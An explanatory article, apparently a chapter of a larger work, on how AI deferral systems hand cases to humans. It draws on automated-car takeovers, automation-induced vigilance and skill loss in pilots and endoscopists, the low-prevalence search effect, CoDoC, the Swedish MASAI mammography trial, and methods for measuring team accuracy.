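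The formula overestimates the value of a last-moment takeover. Liang and colleagues found signs of rushed control when drivers had less than a second for evasive action. Requiring one spare second moves both flipping points one second later. Requiring a five-second buffer moves them to 8.7 and 11.5 seconds, so the film-watcher should not get the car even with ten seconds' notice. However, real drivers hurry when time is short, so more than 38% of film-watchers might respond within three seconds. Hurrying would probably make them drive worse, which would also lower q.

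### When neither the car nor the driver is fit to act

Suppose heavy spray from a lorry cuts the car's chance of coping to 30%, while the driver is watching a film and has three seconds to take over. The rule now favours a handover because the driver's chance is higher, at 36%, even though the handover would probably fail. The rule compares only these two options, so it selects one even when both are poor.

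A third option is to stop the car with a minimum-risk manoeuvre. If s is the chance that this ends safely, the car should choose the option with the largest of p, P(T ≤ B) · q and s. With s at 70%, it should start braking. Flight 447 didn't have this option, because an aircraft can't stop in the air.

Regulation 157 allows the car to alert the driver and slow down at the same time, which gives the driver more time to respond. A car at 100 km/h that is six seconds from the roadworks has 167 metres left. If it brakes to 60 km/h at 4 metres per second squared, it reaches them in about nine seconds, which is long enough to make a handover to the film-watcher in the earlier example worthwhile. The Regulation also lets a driver who responds only after the minimum-risk manoeuvre has begun take over while the car is braking.

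Stopping has its own dangers, especially in a live lane with fast traffic behind, and it relies on brakes and sensors that may have caused the trouble. The Regulation allows for the possibility that a car may no longer meet all its requirements after a severe failure. It is therefore better to act while either the car or the driver is still fit. The Regulation already requires this in part, since the car can't start driving itself unless the driver is available.

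It is less strict once the car is under way. If the monitor finds that the driver has become unavailable, the car issues the usual transition demand and must wait the usual ten seconds before it begins to stop, even though it has evidence that the driver won't respond. That is tolerable while the car can still drive well. But if its sensors begin to fail during the wait, and the failure doesn't count as severe, the car can only slow down and isn't allowed to start the minimum-risk manoeuvre until the ten seconds are up.

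## Colonoscopy and airline flying: vigilance and skill when humans are rarely needed

A driver who rarely has to take over from an automated car gets little practice at doing so. People who handle the cases a model defers face the same problem, because a better model defers fewer cases. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. She argued that engineers automate a job because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave that operator to monitor the automation and handle whatever they could not automate. People are bad at monitoring, and their skill fades once a machine does the routine work that maintained it. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely step in.

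Her argument covers the loss of both vigilance and skill. Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for a rare event, can lapse within half an hour and return after a change of task, while skill fades over months or years. An alarm that restores a pilot's attention in a second can't restore a method of diagnosis he hasn't practised for years.

### Noticing a single failure

Molloy and Parasuraman tested vigilance in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). Volunteers in a simple flight simulation kept an aircraft on target and managed its fuel while automation handled the engine gauges. The automation failed once in a 30-minute session. More volunteers noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, and those using the automation did worse than those who had been controlling the engines by hand. Volunteers who had only the gauges to watch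 noticed the failure equally well early and late.

Competing work also mattered in an earlier experiment, published by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in 1993. When people had other tasks to do, after about 20 minutes they caught far fewer failures if the automation's reliability had been constant than if it had varied. When monitoring was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently either way. People seem to have missed failures because they moved their attention to the tasks that needed it, which is sensible while the automation works, and not simply because they tired of looking at gauges.

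No alarm signaled the failure in these experiments. A deferral system does flag the cases it hands over, so this kind of lapse matters most for the errors its rejector misses. A supervisor looking for mistakes among the cases the model kept is in much the same position as Molloy and Parasuraman's volunteers, and usually has other work to do.

### Missing what is rarely there

People can look directly at a case and still miss what is in it. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

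Many laboratories have since found the same effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It distinguished between sensitivity, which is a searcher's ability to tell targets from other things, and the criterion, which is how much evidence the searcher requires before answering "present". When targets were rare, the criterion became stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity did not reliably change.

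A stricter criterion alone can greatly raise the miss rate. Suppose the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 2 for pictures with a target and on 0 for empty pictures. A searcher who answers "present" when the evidence is above 1.0 misses 16% of targets and raises false alarms on 16% of empty pictures. Moving the criterion to 1.5 almost doubles the misses, to 31%, and cuts the false alarms to 7%. If targets are rare, that shift reduces the total number of errors. It is harmful only because missing a tumour or weapon is so much worse than raising a false alarm.

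The true average shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because the smallest studies found the largest effects, a common sign that weaker results went unpublished. Some laboratory misses are also hasty key presses, which people correct if the program lets them. But professionals show the effect too, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between them and novices.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested the effect of prevalence in a working clinic in 2013. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, so half the cases they saw had cancer, and they missed 12% of the cancers. Readers in a test session also know that no patient will be called back, so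 prevalence may not explain the whole gap.

Detection is even worse for the rarest targets. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) used data from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of forbidden item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

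### How a deferral rule changes the mix

A deferral rule changes the mix of cases the human sees, and it can make a rare finding more common. In the chest X-ray test by Pesenti and colleagues, the methods deferred rare cases at about four or five times the overall rate. If the test images had the same mix as the training images and the methods met their 10% target, the rarer class made up about 3% of all images but 12% to 16% of the deferred ones. Judging by the low-prevalence studies, a radiologist who read only the deferred images should miss the finding less often than if she read every image. But more than half of the rare cases stay with the model, so she never sees them.

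The cases a model defers can also come mostly from one class. When Pesenti and colleagues made one type of galaxy scarcer in the training images, its share of the deferred images rose from about half to about 90% under two of the three methods, and from 46% to 67% under the third.

Their experiment with people used splits of that size. Each participant sorted 150 deferred images, of which 90% were smooth galaxies in one group, 10% in another and 50% in the third. Participants who saw mostly smooth galaxies classified 62% of the smooth ones correctly, compared with 72% in the balanced group and 79% in the group that rarely saw them. Raw accuracy was about 65% in both lopsided groups and 75% in the balanced group. The lopsided groups scored lower because most of their images were of the type they did worse on. Weighting the two types equally gives 74% for the mostly smooth group, and the overall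 difference between groups was not statistically significant. The strong result is the interaction, in which people did worse on whichever type was common.

This is the opposite of the low-prevalence effect, in which people overlook the rare type. Pesenti and colleagues' explanation, taken from research on exams, is that a long run of the same answer makes people doubtful. In the lopsided groups, people who changed their answer after a long run of identical ones were more often wrong. Accuracy did not fall over the session, so fatigue is an unlikely cause.

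Lack of feedback is another possible explanation, and it is compatible with the exam explanation. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and others in which people sorted items one at a time without feedback. As one category became rarer, people stretched it to include more borderline items. Telling people the right answer after each item reversed the effect. The galaxy participants got no feedback, so they may have stretched the rare category at the expense of the common one. In search tasks, however, withholding feedback mostly weakens the bias against rare targets and doesn't reverse it.

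If this is right, experts in a deferral system could tend to miss the rare class when they get immediate feedback on every answer, and to see it too often when they get none. Many hospitals and banks are closer to giving no feedback.

### Airline pilots without their automation

The best cockpit evidence on skill comes from Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. They put 16 working airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and took away different parts of the automation. A copilot working for the experimenters carried out routine orders but gave no advice.

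The pilots could still fly by hand. During arrivals, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude on 10% of occasions without the autopilot and 2% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their one clear weakness was in breaking off a landing and climbing away, when they strayed from the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions in one of the two hand-flying conditions and 2 of 32 in the other.

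They did much worse at the thinking that manual flight requires. Without the computer that stores the route and tracks the aircraft along it, the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons and paper charts. All but one could still tune the beacon and fly to it. But seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the permitted minimum. Only one pilot made no significant error. None of them ever practised this kind of navigation at work.

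Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the warnings that would have identified them:

| Fault | Remarked on a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading was wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeeds were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

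Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong. Their main difficulty was working out what it was before it did harm, rather than staying vigilant. In the airspeed failure, which was similar to the one on flight 447, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots had no more than two stall warnings, and the others had between four and 13.

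The pattern matches an older experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971), who trained pilots and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots retained their skill at handling the controls, but their memory for procedures had deteriorated. Casner's pilots had kept flying, but the automation had taken over the procedures.

About every two minutes, the experimenters also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7% when they flew without autopilot or flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more also had more stall warnings in the airspeed failure (a correlation of 0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they follow what the automation is doing and lose them if they stop monitoring it. The study can't confirm this with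 16 volunteers, each tested only once. It shows which skills were weak but not whether they had declined, and pilots who find diagnosis hard may be less attentive in general.

### Doctors without their polyp detector

In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps. Adenomas are polyps that can turn into cancer, and the adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Computer-aided detection marks suspected polyps on the screen. The doctor still carries out every examination, so the system does not defer, but it raises Bainbridge's question of what happens to the person's own ability.

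Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided colonoscopies before and after four Polish centres introduced a detection system, in a study published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for other recorded factors.

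The study wasn't randomised, so something else that changed between the two periods could explain the result. The review lists seasonal variation, general trends and a different mix of patients as possibilities. Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill they have practised for years, so a change of habit is more plausible. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, cite a study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when a detection system was running.

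Pedersen and colleagues ran the most direct follow-up. Thirteen Norwegian doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the system, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before | With the system | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
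| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The system helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Their apparent gain after it was turned off disappears once the analysis accounts for differences between doctors, because those who found few polyps in every phase did few examinations in the last phase. Neither group became significantly better or worse after the system was turned off.

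This is weaker evidence against skill loss than it looks. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one is still possible. Also, the Polish doctors did their unaided examinations during a period when they still used the system for others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade after the system is removed. That recovery would be of little help with a deferral system, which stays in use between the cases it hands to a human.

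Two other studies found no harm. Okumura and colleagues (2026) followed doctors for three years after a detection system arrived and saw no decline in their unaided detection rates, although ordinary learning over that time could have hidden one. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with such a system later did better without it. On balance, doctors may plausibly come to depend on the marker in the short term, but a lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy looks unproven.

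### An illustration: when the threshold changes the human

If people get worse as the model defers to them less often, the standard deferral rule can choose the wrong threshold. In an invented example, a model handles 1,000 scans in four groups. It is right on 60% of the 50 scans in group A, 80% of the 50 in group B, 88% of the 100 in group C and 99% of the 800 in group D. A radiologist was right 85% of the time when she read every scan, and we assume she is equally accurate on all four groups.

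The standard rule defers wherever she beats the model, which means groups A and B. But suppose her accuracy depends on how many scans she gets:

| Groups deferred | Deferral rate | Expected errors if she stays at 85% | Her actual accuracy | Expected errors in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 50 | – | 50 |
| A | 5% | 37.5 | 66% | 47 |
| A and B | 10% | 35 | 75% | 45 |
| A, B and C | 20% | 38 | 84% | 40 |

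If her accuracy were fixed, the best threshold would defer scans on which the model is less than 85% likely to be right. Because her accuracy improves with practice, it is better to raise the threshold to, say, 90% and defer group C as well. She makes 16 errors on group C, where the model would have made 12, but the extra practice cuts her errors on groups A and B from 25 to 16.

Only updating the estimate of the human's accuracy makes the problem worse. Her measured accuracy under the original threshold is 75%, so the standard rule gives group B back to the model, which is right 80% of the time. Now she sees only group A, and her accuracy drops to 66%. The allocation then stops changing, because 66% still beats the model's 60% on group A, and the team makes 47 errors.

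The correct rule needs an extra term. Write d for the deferral rate, q(d) for the human's accuracy at that rate and q′(d) for how fast accuracy rises as the rate increases. The share of correct answers from the human is d · q(d), and deferring slightly more changes it by q(d) + d · q′(d) for each extra unit of d. The model gives up p, its chance of being right on the case at the threshold. So the team gains from deferring that case if

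q(d) + d · q′(d) > p.

The second term is the value of practice across all the cases the human already receives. If the human's accuracy is fixed, this term is zero and the standard rule applies. The term can be negative when the human receives cases at a high rate, because more cases cause fatigue.

Which threshold is better depends on how her accuracy changes with the share of scans she reads. If reading 20% of the scans raised her accuracy only to 80%, deferring group C would produce 48 errors, and the original threshold would be better. The studies of pilots and doctors don't measure this relationship. They compare at most two or three conditions, and none varied how often a deferral rule called on the person.

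### Extra cases for practice

Group C in the illustration consists of practice deferrals, which are cases sent to the human even though the model would probably do better. The closest experimental support comes from *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996). Participants in a flight simulation worked through three 30-minute sessions while automation handled the engine gauges, and at first they caught few of its failures. Some of them took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, and they caught significantly more failures after the automation resumed. Returning the task only to people who had been monitoring poorly also worked.

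Ten minutes of manual work in an hour and a half is a modest burden. But the experiment measured attention on the same day, so it provides little evidence about whether occasional practice preserves a skill for years.

In the illustration, practice raises the radiologist's workload from 100 scans to 200 and adds four errors in group C. A hospital could avoid those errors by using the model's answers for group C and treating hers as practice, which would reduce total errors to 36. She would have to take the same care with the practice scans, so it would help not to tell her which ones they are. Practice in a car is harder to arrange because each practice takeover could itself go wrong.

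### Test cases with known answers

Inserting cases with known answers makes rare targets seem less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had people search for letters that appeared in few displays. They mixed in extra displays that always contained a target, and told people afterwards where it was. In one experiment, with 32 people, this raised detection of real targets from 68.0% to 75.6% without a significant change in false alarms. Several other methods failed in earlier research, including making people wait before answering and pointing out parts of the picture they had not looked at.

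The benefit was narrow. When every test display contained a T, people got better at finding Ts but not Os, which were just as rare. Eye tracking suggested that this was because the tests drew people's eyes towards shapes like the ones they had been tested on, but did not make them search more of the display. This is a serious limit for deferral, because designers can insert only the kinds of case they already know about, while the cases a model passes on may be novel.

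The method also added a lot of work, with 50 test displays for every 150 real ones. Airports already do something similar by projecting fake weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, mainly to train and monitor screeners. This adds little work because a computer inserts the weapon into the image of a bag that the screener has to inspect anyway. Test scans would take a radiologist extra time, and she would need to be told that a scan was a test before anyone tried to call in the patient.

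### Simulators

Simulators can present failures that almost never happen in real work, but there is only weak evidence that current training does this well. In Casner's study, seven of the 16 pilots said that their airline's refresher courses at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the three faults no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots learn to recognise the few familiar failures that the courses rehearse, but don't learn to diagnose unfamiliar ones.

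Full simulators are expensive and take pilots away from flying. Since the weak skills were mental, Casner and colleagues suggest that cheaper programs on an ordinary computer might maintain them. A radiology department could do this even more easily, because radiologists can practise on old scans.

### Scheduled manual work

The simplest remedy is to switch the automation off from time to time. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots sometimes flew without the autopilot to stay sharp, but only two also switched off the flight director, which displays bars showing how to steer. Casner and colleagues think that following these bars by hand probably does not keep a pilot's instrument scanning sharp. Manual work preserves the skills it uses, so scheduled practice has to include navigating and diagnosing as well as steering.

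In the Polish study, the 19 doctors averaged 34 unaided examinations each, or nearly three a week, in the three months after the detection system was introduced, and their detection rate still fell. If the system caused that fall, regular unaided practice alone may not be enough to maintain skill.

When professionals work unaided to keep up their skills, the people they serve bear any loss in quality. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in about eight more examinations per 100 with the system than before they had it. The system made no measurable difference for the experienced doctors, so their patients would lose little in unaided sessions. A hospital would also most want to call on these doctors when the system fails.

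## Wildlife photographs and breast scans: measuring what the team gets right

Giving a radiologist extra scans for practice can add a few errors now but prevent more later. A hospital can judge such a policy only by the team outcome, which is the number of errors on all its scans, whether the model or the radiologist read them. Researchers in selective prediction usually report only the error rate on the cases the model keeps. As in the example of the clerk, the two measures can favour different policies.

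### A better curve and a worse team

Suppose a model and a human check 1,000 photographs from automatic cameras for animals. If each of them labelled every photograph, they would make these errors:

| Photographs | Number | Model's errors | Human's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 800 | 8 | 8 |
| Distant animals | 100 | 50 | 45 |
| Glare | 100 | 30 | 5 |

The human has time for only 100 photographs. Policy A sends her the photographs of distant animals, because the model is least reliable on those. Policy B sends her the photographs with glare.

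| Policy | Model's errors on kept photographs | Error rate on kept photographs | Human's errors on deferred photographs | Team errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deferral | 88 | 8.8% | – | 88 |
| A | 38 | 4.2% | 45 | 83 |
| B | 58 | 6.4% | 5 | 63 |

Policy A leaves the model with a lower error rate than policy B does, but the team makes 20 more errors. The human also struggles to see distant animals, so deferring those photographs mostly replaces the model's mistakes with hers. If she had time for 200 photographs, both policies would defer both difficult groups, and the team would make 58 errors under each. Policy A's risk–coverage curve is therefore lower between 80% and 100% coverage and the same as policy B's everywhere else.

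Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the area under it, which is the error rate on kept cases averaged over all levels of coverage. Lower is better, and policy A scores 1.7% against 1.9% for policy B. Two variants correct known faults in this measure. The excess area subtracts the smallest area possible for a model with the same overall error rate, so that a model's accuracy doesn't hide a poor confidence score. Both policies use the same model here, so the subtraction doesn't change their order. The area under the generalised risk–coverage curve divides the model's errors by all cases instead of the kept ones, which stops a single confident mistake from dominating at low coverage. It is 1.2% for policy A and 1.4% for policy B. All three measures favour policy A because none of them uses the human's answers.

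### Telling people that the model has deferred

Real people and models tend to fail on the same photographs. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using pictures from Snapshot Serengeti, a project in which volunteers label images from motion-triggered cameras. About 70% of the images contain no animal, because heat or wind set off the camera. A group of models gives each image a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of an animal, and the system defers if the score falls between two thresholds.

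The researchers chose the thresholds from the volunteers' past labels. In those records, individual volunteers labelled 96.1% of the images correctly and the models 97.2%. Always choosing the correct label when either had it would have given 99.4% accuracy. The system deferred about 1% of images. On the test images, the models were 97.8% accurate on the ones they kept and 57.7% accurate on the ones they deferred.

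Bondi and colleagues then recruited 198 people online and showed each person 80 deferred images, chosen so that the models were right about exactly half. Each person saw 20 images with a message that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, 20 with both and 20 with neither. Nobody learned that the model had deferred all 80.

| Message shown with the image | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
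| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56.6% |
| Both | about 59% |

The two approximate figures come from the researchers' published averages. Across all the images, accuracy was 3.0 points higher when people knew about the deferral and 2.4 points lower when they saw the prediction. Both differences were statistically significant.

Showing the prediction did harm because wrong predictions influenced people more than correct ones did. When the prediction was the only message, it raised accuracy by 5.1 points on images the model had right and lowered it by 8.7 points on images the model had wrong, where people scored 41.9%, worse than guessing. Bondi and colleagues point out that people already agreed with most of the correct predictions, so those could change fewer answers. People also followed the model more when they were unsure of their own answer.

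Even when people weren't shown the model's prediction, they correctly classified 66.3% of the images the model got right but only 50.5% of those it got wrong. They were essentially guessing on the images where the team most needed them. A deferral rule based on the volunteers' usual 96% accuracy would have badly overestimated how much they could help.

The benefit of announcing a deferral is harder to explain. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people expected a difficult image and concentrated harder, and they recommend that future studies record how long people take. The benefit also might not last. In the experiment, the message appeared with only some images, but in normal use people would see only deferred images. The message would then appear every time, and people might stop noticing it. Two specialists who took the same test also did better when they knew about the deferral, though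 the researchers don't expect the same pattern with every dataset or every kind of user.

### CoDoC and the limits of past records

The volunteers made their past labels without a deferral system, and the experiment showed that knowing about a deferral changes people's accuracy. The same problem affects CoDoC, a system for medical scans that researchers at Google and DeepMind describe in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022).

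Hospitals usually can't retrain a commercial diagnostic model, so CoDoC leaves the model unchanged and uses only its confidence score. It learns from past cases, each with the model's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true answer, such as a biopsy result. For each score, it estimates how deferring to a clinician would change sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. The designer chooses a weight for each, and CoDoC defers at scores where the weighted sum of the two changes is positive.

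In an invented example, a model reports cancer when its score is above 0.5. Among women with lower scores, a clinician catches 60% of the cancers and wrongly recalls 5% of the healthy women. Scores around 0.4 cover 2% of all cancers and 1% of healthy scans. Deferring those scans raises sensitivity by 1.2 percentage points and lowers specificity by 0.05 points, so CoDoC defers them if the two measures count equally. Scores near zero cover 0.1% of cancers and 20% of healthy scans. Deferring those would raise sensitivity by 0.06 points and lower specificity by a full point, so CoDoC leaves them to the model.

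Few scans in a typical collection show cancer, so many pairs of thresholds can fit the past cases equally well. CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores to choose one pair. Smoothing worked better than a plain search for thresholds when there were fewer than 1,000 cases to learn from, but made almost no difference with large collections.

The main test used British screening records of 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In Britain two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. When CoDoC deferred a case, the decision came from that whole process.

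| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to favour sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to favour specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

When set to favour specificity, CoDoC also reduced the number of human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. The false-alarm rate fell from 3.9% to 3.1%, about a fifth, although Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction.

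The other setting is a less clear improvement, because it would identify about 14 more of the women with cancer but also recall about 250 more healthy women. Dvijotham and colleagues count its specificity as "non-inferior" because they allowed a loss of up to five percentage points. A loss that large would more than double the false alarms, from 3.9% of healthy women to 8.9%.

CoDoC helped less in a second task, deciding from chest X-rays who needed a laboratory test for tuberculosis. It improved three of five commercial models. For the two most accurate ones, the researchers let the deferral rule use up to ten separate ranges of scores and fitted it directly to the test data, which should make any method look better than it is. Even then, CoDoC improved on those two models by almost nothing. Either the radiologists were too rarely right where the models were wrong, or the confidence score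 could not identify the cases where the radiologists were right. This check takes little effort, and a hospital could run it on its own records before buying a deferral system.

All these results come from pairing the model with opinions that clinicians had recorded years earlier. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, state that none of the research took place in real clinical settings. If CoDoC had been in use, radiologists would have read about a third as many mammograms, with a different mix of cases, and might have known that the model was unsure about each one. Reading fewer mammograms could make them less accurate, although they could also miss fewer cancers if a higher share of the scans contained one. The records can't show which effect would be larger.

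Thresholds chosen from past records can also fail on new scans. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports on Google's mammography model in Britain's National Health Service. The model did well on 115,973 past mammograms. The researchers then ran it at 12 working sites, without letting it affect care, and found that the data had shifted enough to require a new threshold.

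### The Swedish screening trial

A randomised trial avoids the problem of past records because the radiologists work with the system during the trial. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), researchers in southwest Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, a commercial AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.

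Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The system was set to give a score of 10 to about a tenth of women. The radiologists always saw the score. For scores of 8 and above, they read the images first unaided and then with marks on the suspicious areas. They were instructed to recall the 1% of women at highest risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

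The final results appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The table combines them with earlier counts from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

| Measure | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
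| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They were 12% less common with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial doesn't establish that AI reduces them. Its main purpose was to rule out an increase of more than 20%, which it narrowly did. This is good evidence that removing the second reader for most women did not cause a large rise in missed cancers.

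The difference in sensitivity was significant, but most of it comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and little from the 11 fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so sensitivity was 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without.

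Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, yet by the end of follow-up doctors had diagnosed about 65 more in the AI group. The control group presumably had more undiagnosed cancers. Later screening will find some of these, and women in the AI group with similar cancers may have benefited from earlier treatment. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those is overdiagnosis. Hernström and colleagues report, somewhat reassuringly, that 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive and that the other 23 included no net increase in the lowest grade. But two years of follow-up can't show how many of the 76 needed treatment.

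At the interim analysis of about 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues counted 46,345 readings with AI and 83,231 without, a 44.3% reduction in workload. The reduction in the full trial was 44.2%.

### How far the Swedish triage resembles deferral

The Swedish system's coverage, in the sense used for selective prediction, was zero, because a radiologist read every mammogram and made the decision. The system resembled deferral only in using a score to decide whether one radiologist or two would read each case.

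The score also estimated how likely a woman was to have cancer, whereas a rejector needs an estimate of how likely the model is to be wrong, or how much more accurate a human would be. CoDoC accepts the model's answer when its score is very high or very low and defers the cases in between. The Swedish system sent the scans with the highest scores to two radiologists, even where the AI was almost certainly right. That makes sense if a missed cancer is the worst error, but a second reader might add more on a scan with a middling score.

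The trial also cannot separate the effect of the triage from the effects of the other changes. Radiologists in the AI group worked with fewer second readers, but they also saw risk scores and marks. It may well be that the scores and marks helped them find the extra cancers, and that the triage only reduced their work. In the wildlife experiment, showing people a prediction made them less accurate, but they were amateurs and saw only images on which the model was unsure. The Swedish radiologists saw scores for every examination, most of which were easy for the AI.

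Because of these differences, the trial's results on real patients, which came from a more cautious policy, do not apply to a hospital that wants to let a model clear some women with no human reader. The CoDoC study tested that policy, but only on past records.

### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

Few organisations can run a trial of 100,000 people for each deferral policy. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) shows what an organisation can learn from a system already in use, where the human has answered only the deferred cases. The effect of deferring a case is the difference between the human's correctness and the model's, which is hard to measure because it requires knowing whether each would have been right.

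If the model is cheap to run, its developers can also record its answer on the cases it defers. They then know the effect on each deferred case. The average is

effect on deferred cases = human's accuracy on them − model's accuracy on them

In the invented example with 1,000 photographs, policy A has an effect of 5 percentage points, because the human correctly identifies 55 of the 100 distant animals and the model 50. Policy B has an effect of 25 points. Team accuracy rises by only 0.5 points under policy A and 2.5 under policy B, because each policy defers one photograph in ten. Palomba and colleagues prove that the rise in team accuracy always equals the effect on deferred cases multiplied by the deferral rate. A system that defers 1% of its cases can therefore greatly improve accuracy on those cases while barely changing overall accuracy.

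Palomba and colleagues applied this to seven deferral methods and five datasets. On CIFAR-10H, having the human label every image improved accuracy by only 1.9 points over the model, but on the 10% of images that the best method would defer, the gain was 26.5 points. On galaxy photographs, deferring lowered accuracy at coverages below 70%, because the model was more accurate than the people. On chest X-rays, deferring 20% of the images improved accuracy on the deferred scans of men by 26.2 points. The gain for women was smaller and not statistically significant. They conclude that deferral helped men but not women, which goes further than the result allows, since a real gain can be too uncertain to detect in a small sample.

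Sometimes nobody can see the model's answers on the deferred cases, because running the model may be expensive or its owner may refuse to show them to an auditor. A hospital that adds a model to a process run by doctors has the reverse problem, because the doctors no longer read the cases the model handles. In both situations, each case has an answer from either the model or a human, but not both.

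The threshold offers a way round this. Cases just below it are nearly the same as cases just above it, but the model answers the former and the human the latter. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design and use it, for example, to study scholarships that go to everyone above a certain mark. Suppose a system defers when its reject score is 0.60 or more:

| Reject score | Who answers | Correct answers |
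|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.55 | model | 80% |
| 0.55–0.60 | model | 76% |
| 0.60–0.65 | human | 84% |
| 0.65–0.70 | human | 82% |

The model's accuracy falls by four points from one band to the next, so a straight line through its two results reaches 74% at 0.60. A line through the human's results reaches 85% there. Deferring at the threshold therefore improves accuracy by about 11 points, and the system should probably lower the threshold and defer more. If only accuracy matters, this gap would be zero at the best threshold. In artificial data, Palomba and colleagues found that the estimated gap was close to zero at the coverages with the highest team accuracy.

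The estimate applies only near the threshold. In the example, it doesn't show whether the human would do better on cases with a score of 0.1. It also assumes that neither party's accuracy jumps at the threshold for some other reason. If the software rounded every doubtful scan up to exactly 0.60, the cases on the two sides would be of different kinds and the comparison would fail. The estimate also needs many cases close to the threshold. On the four real datasets, most of the estimates were not statistically significant.

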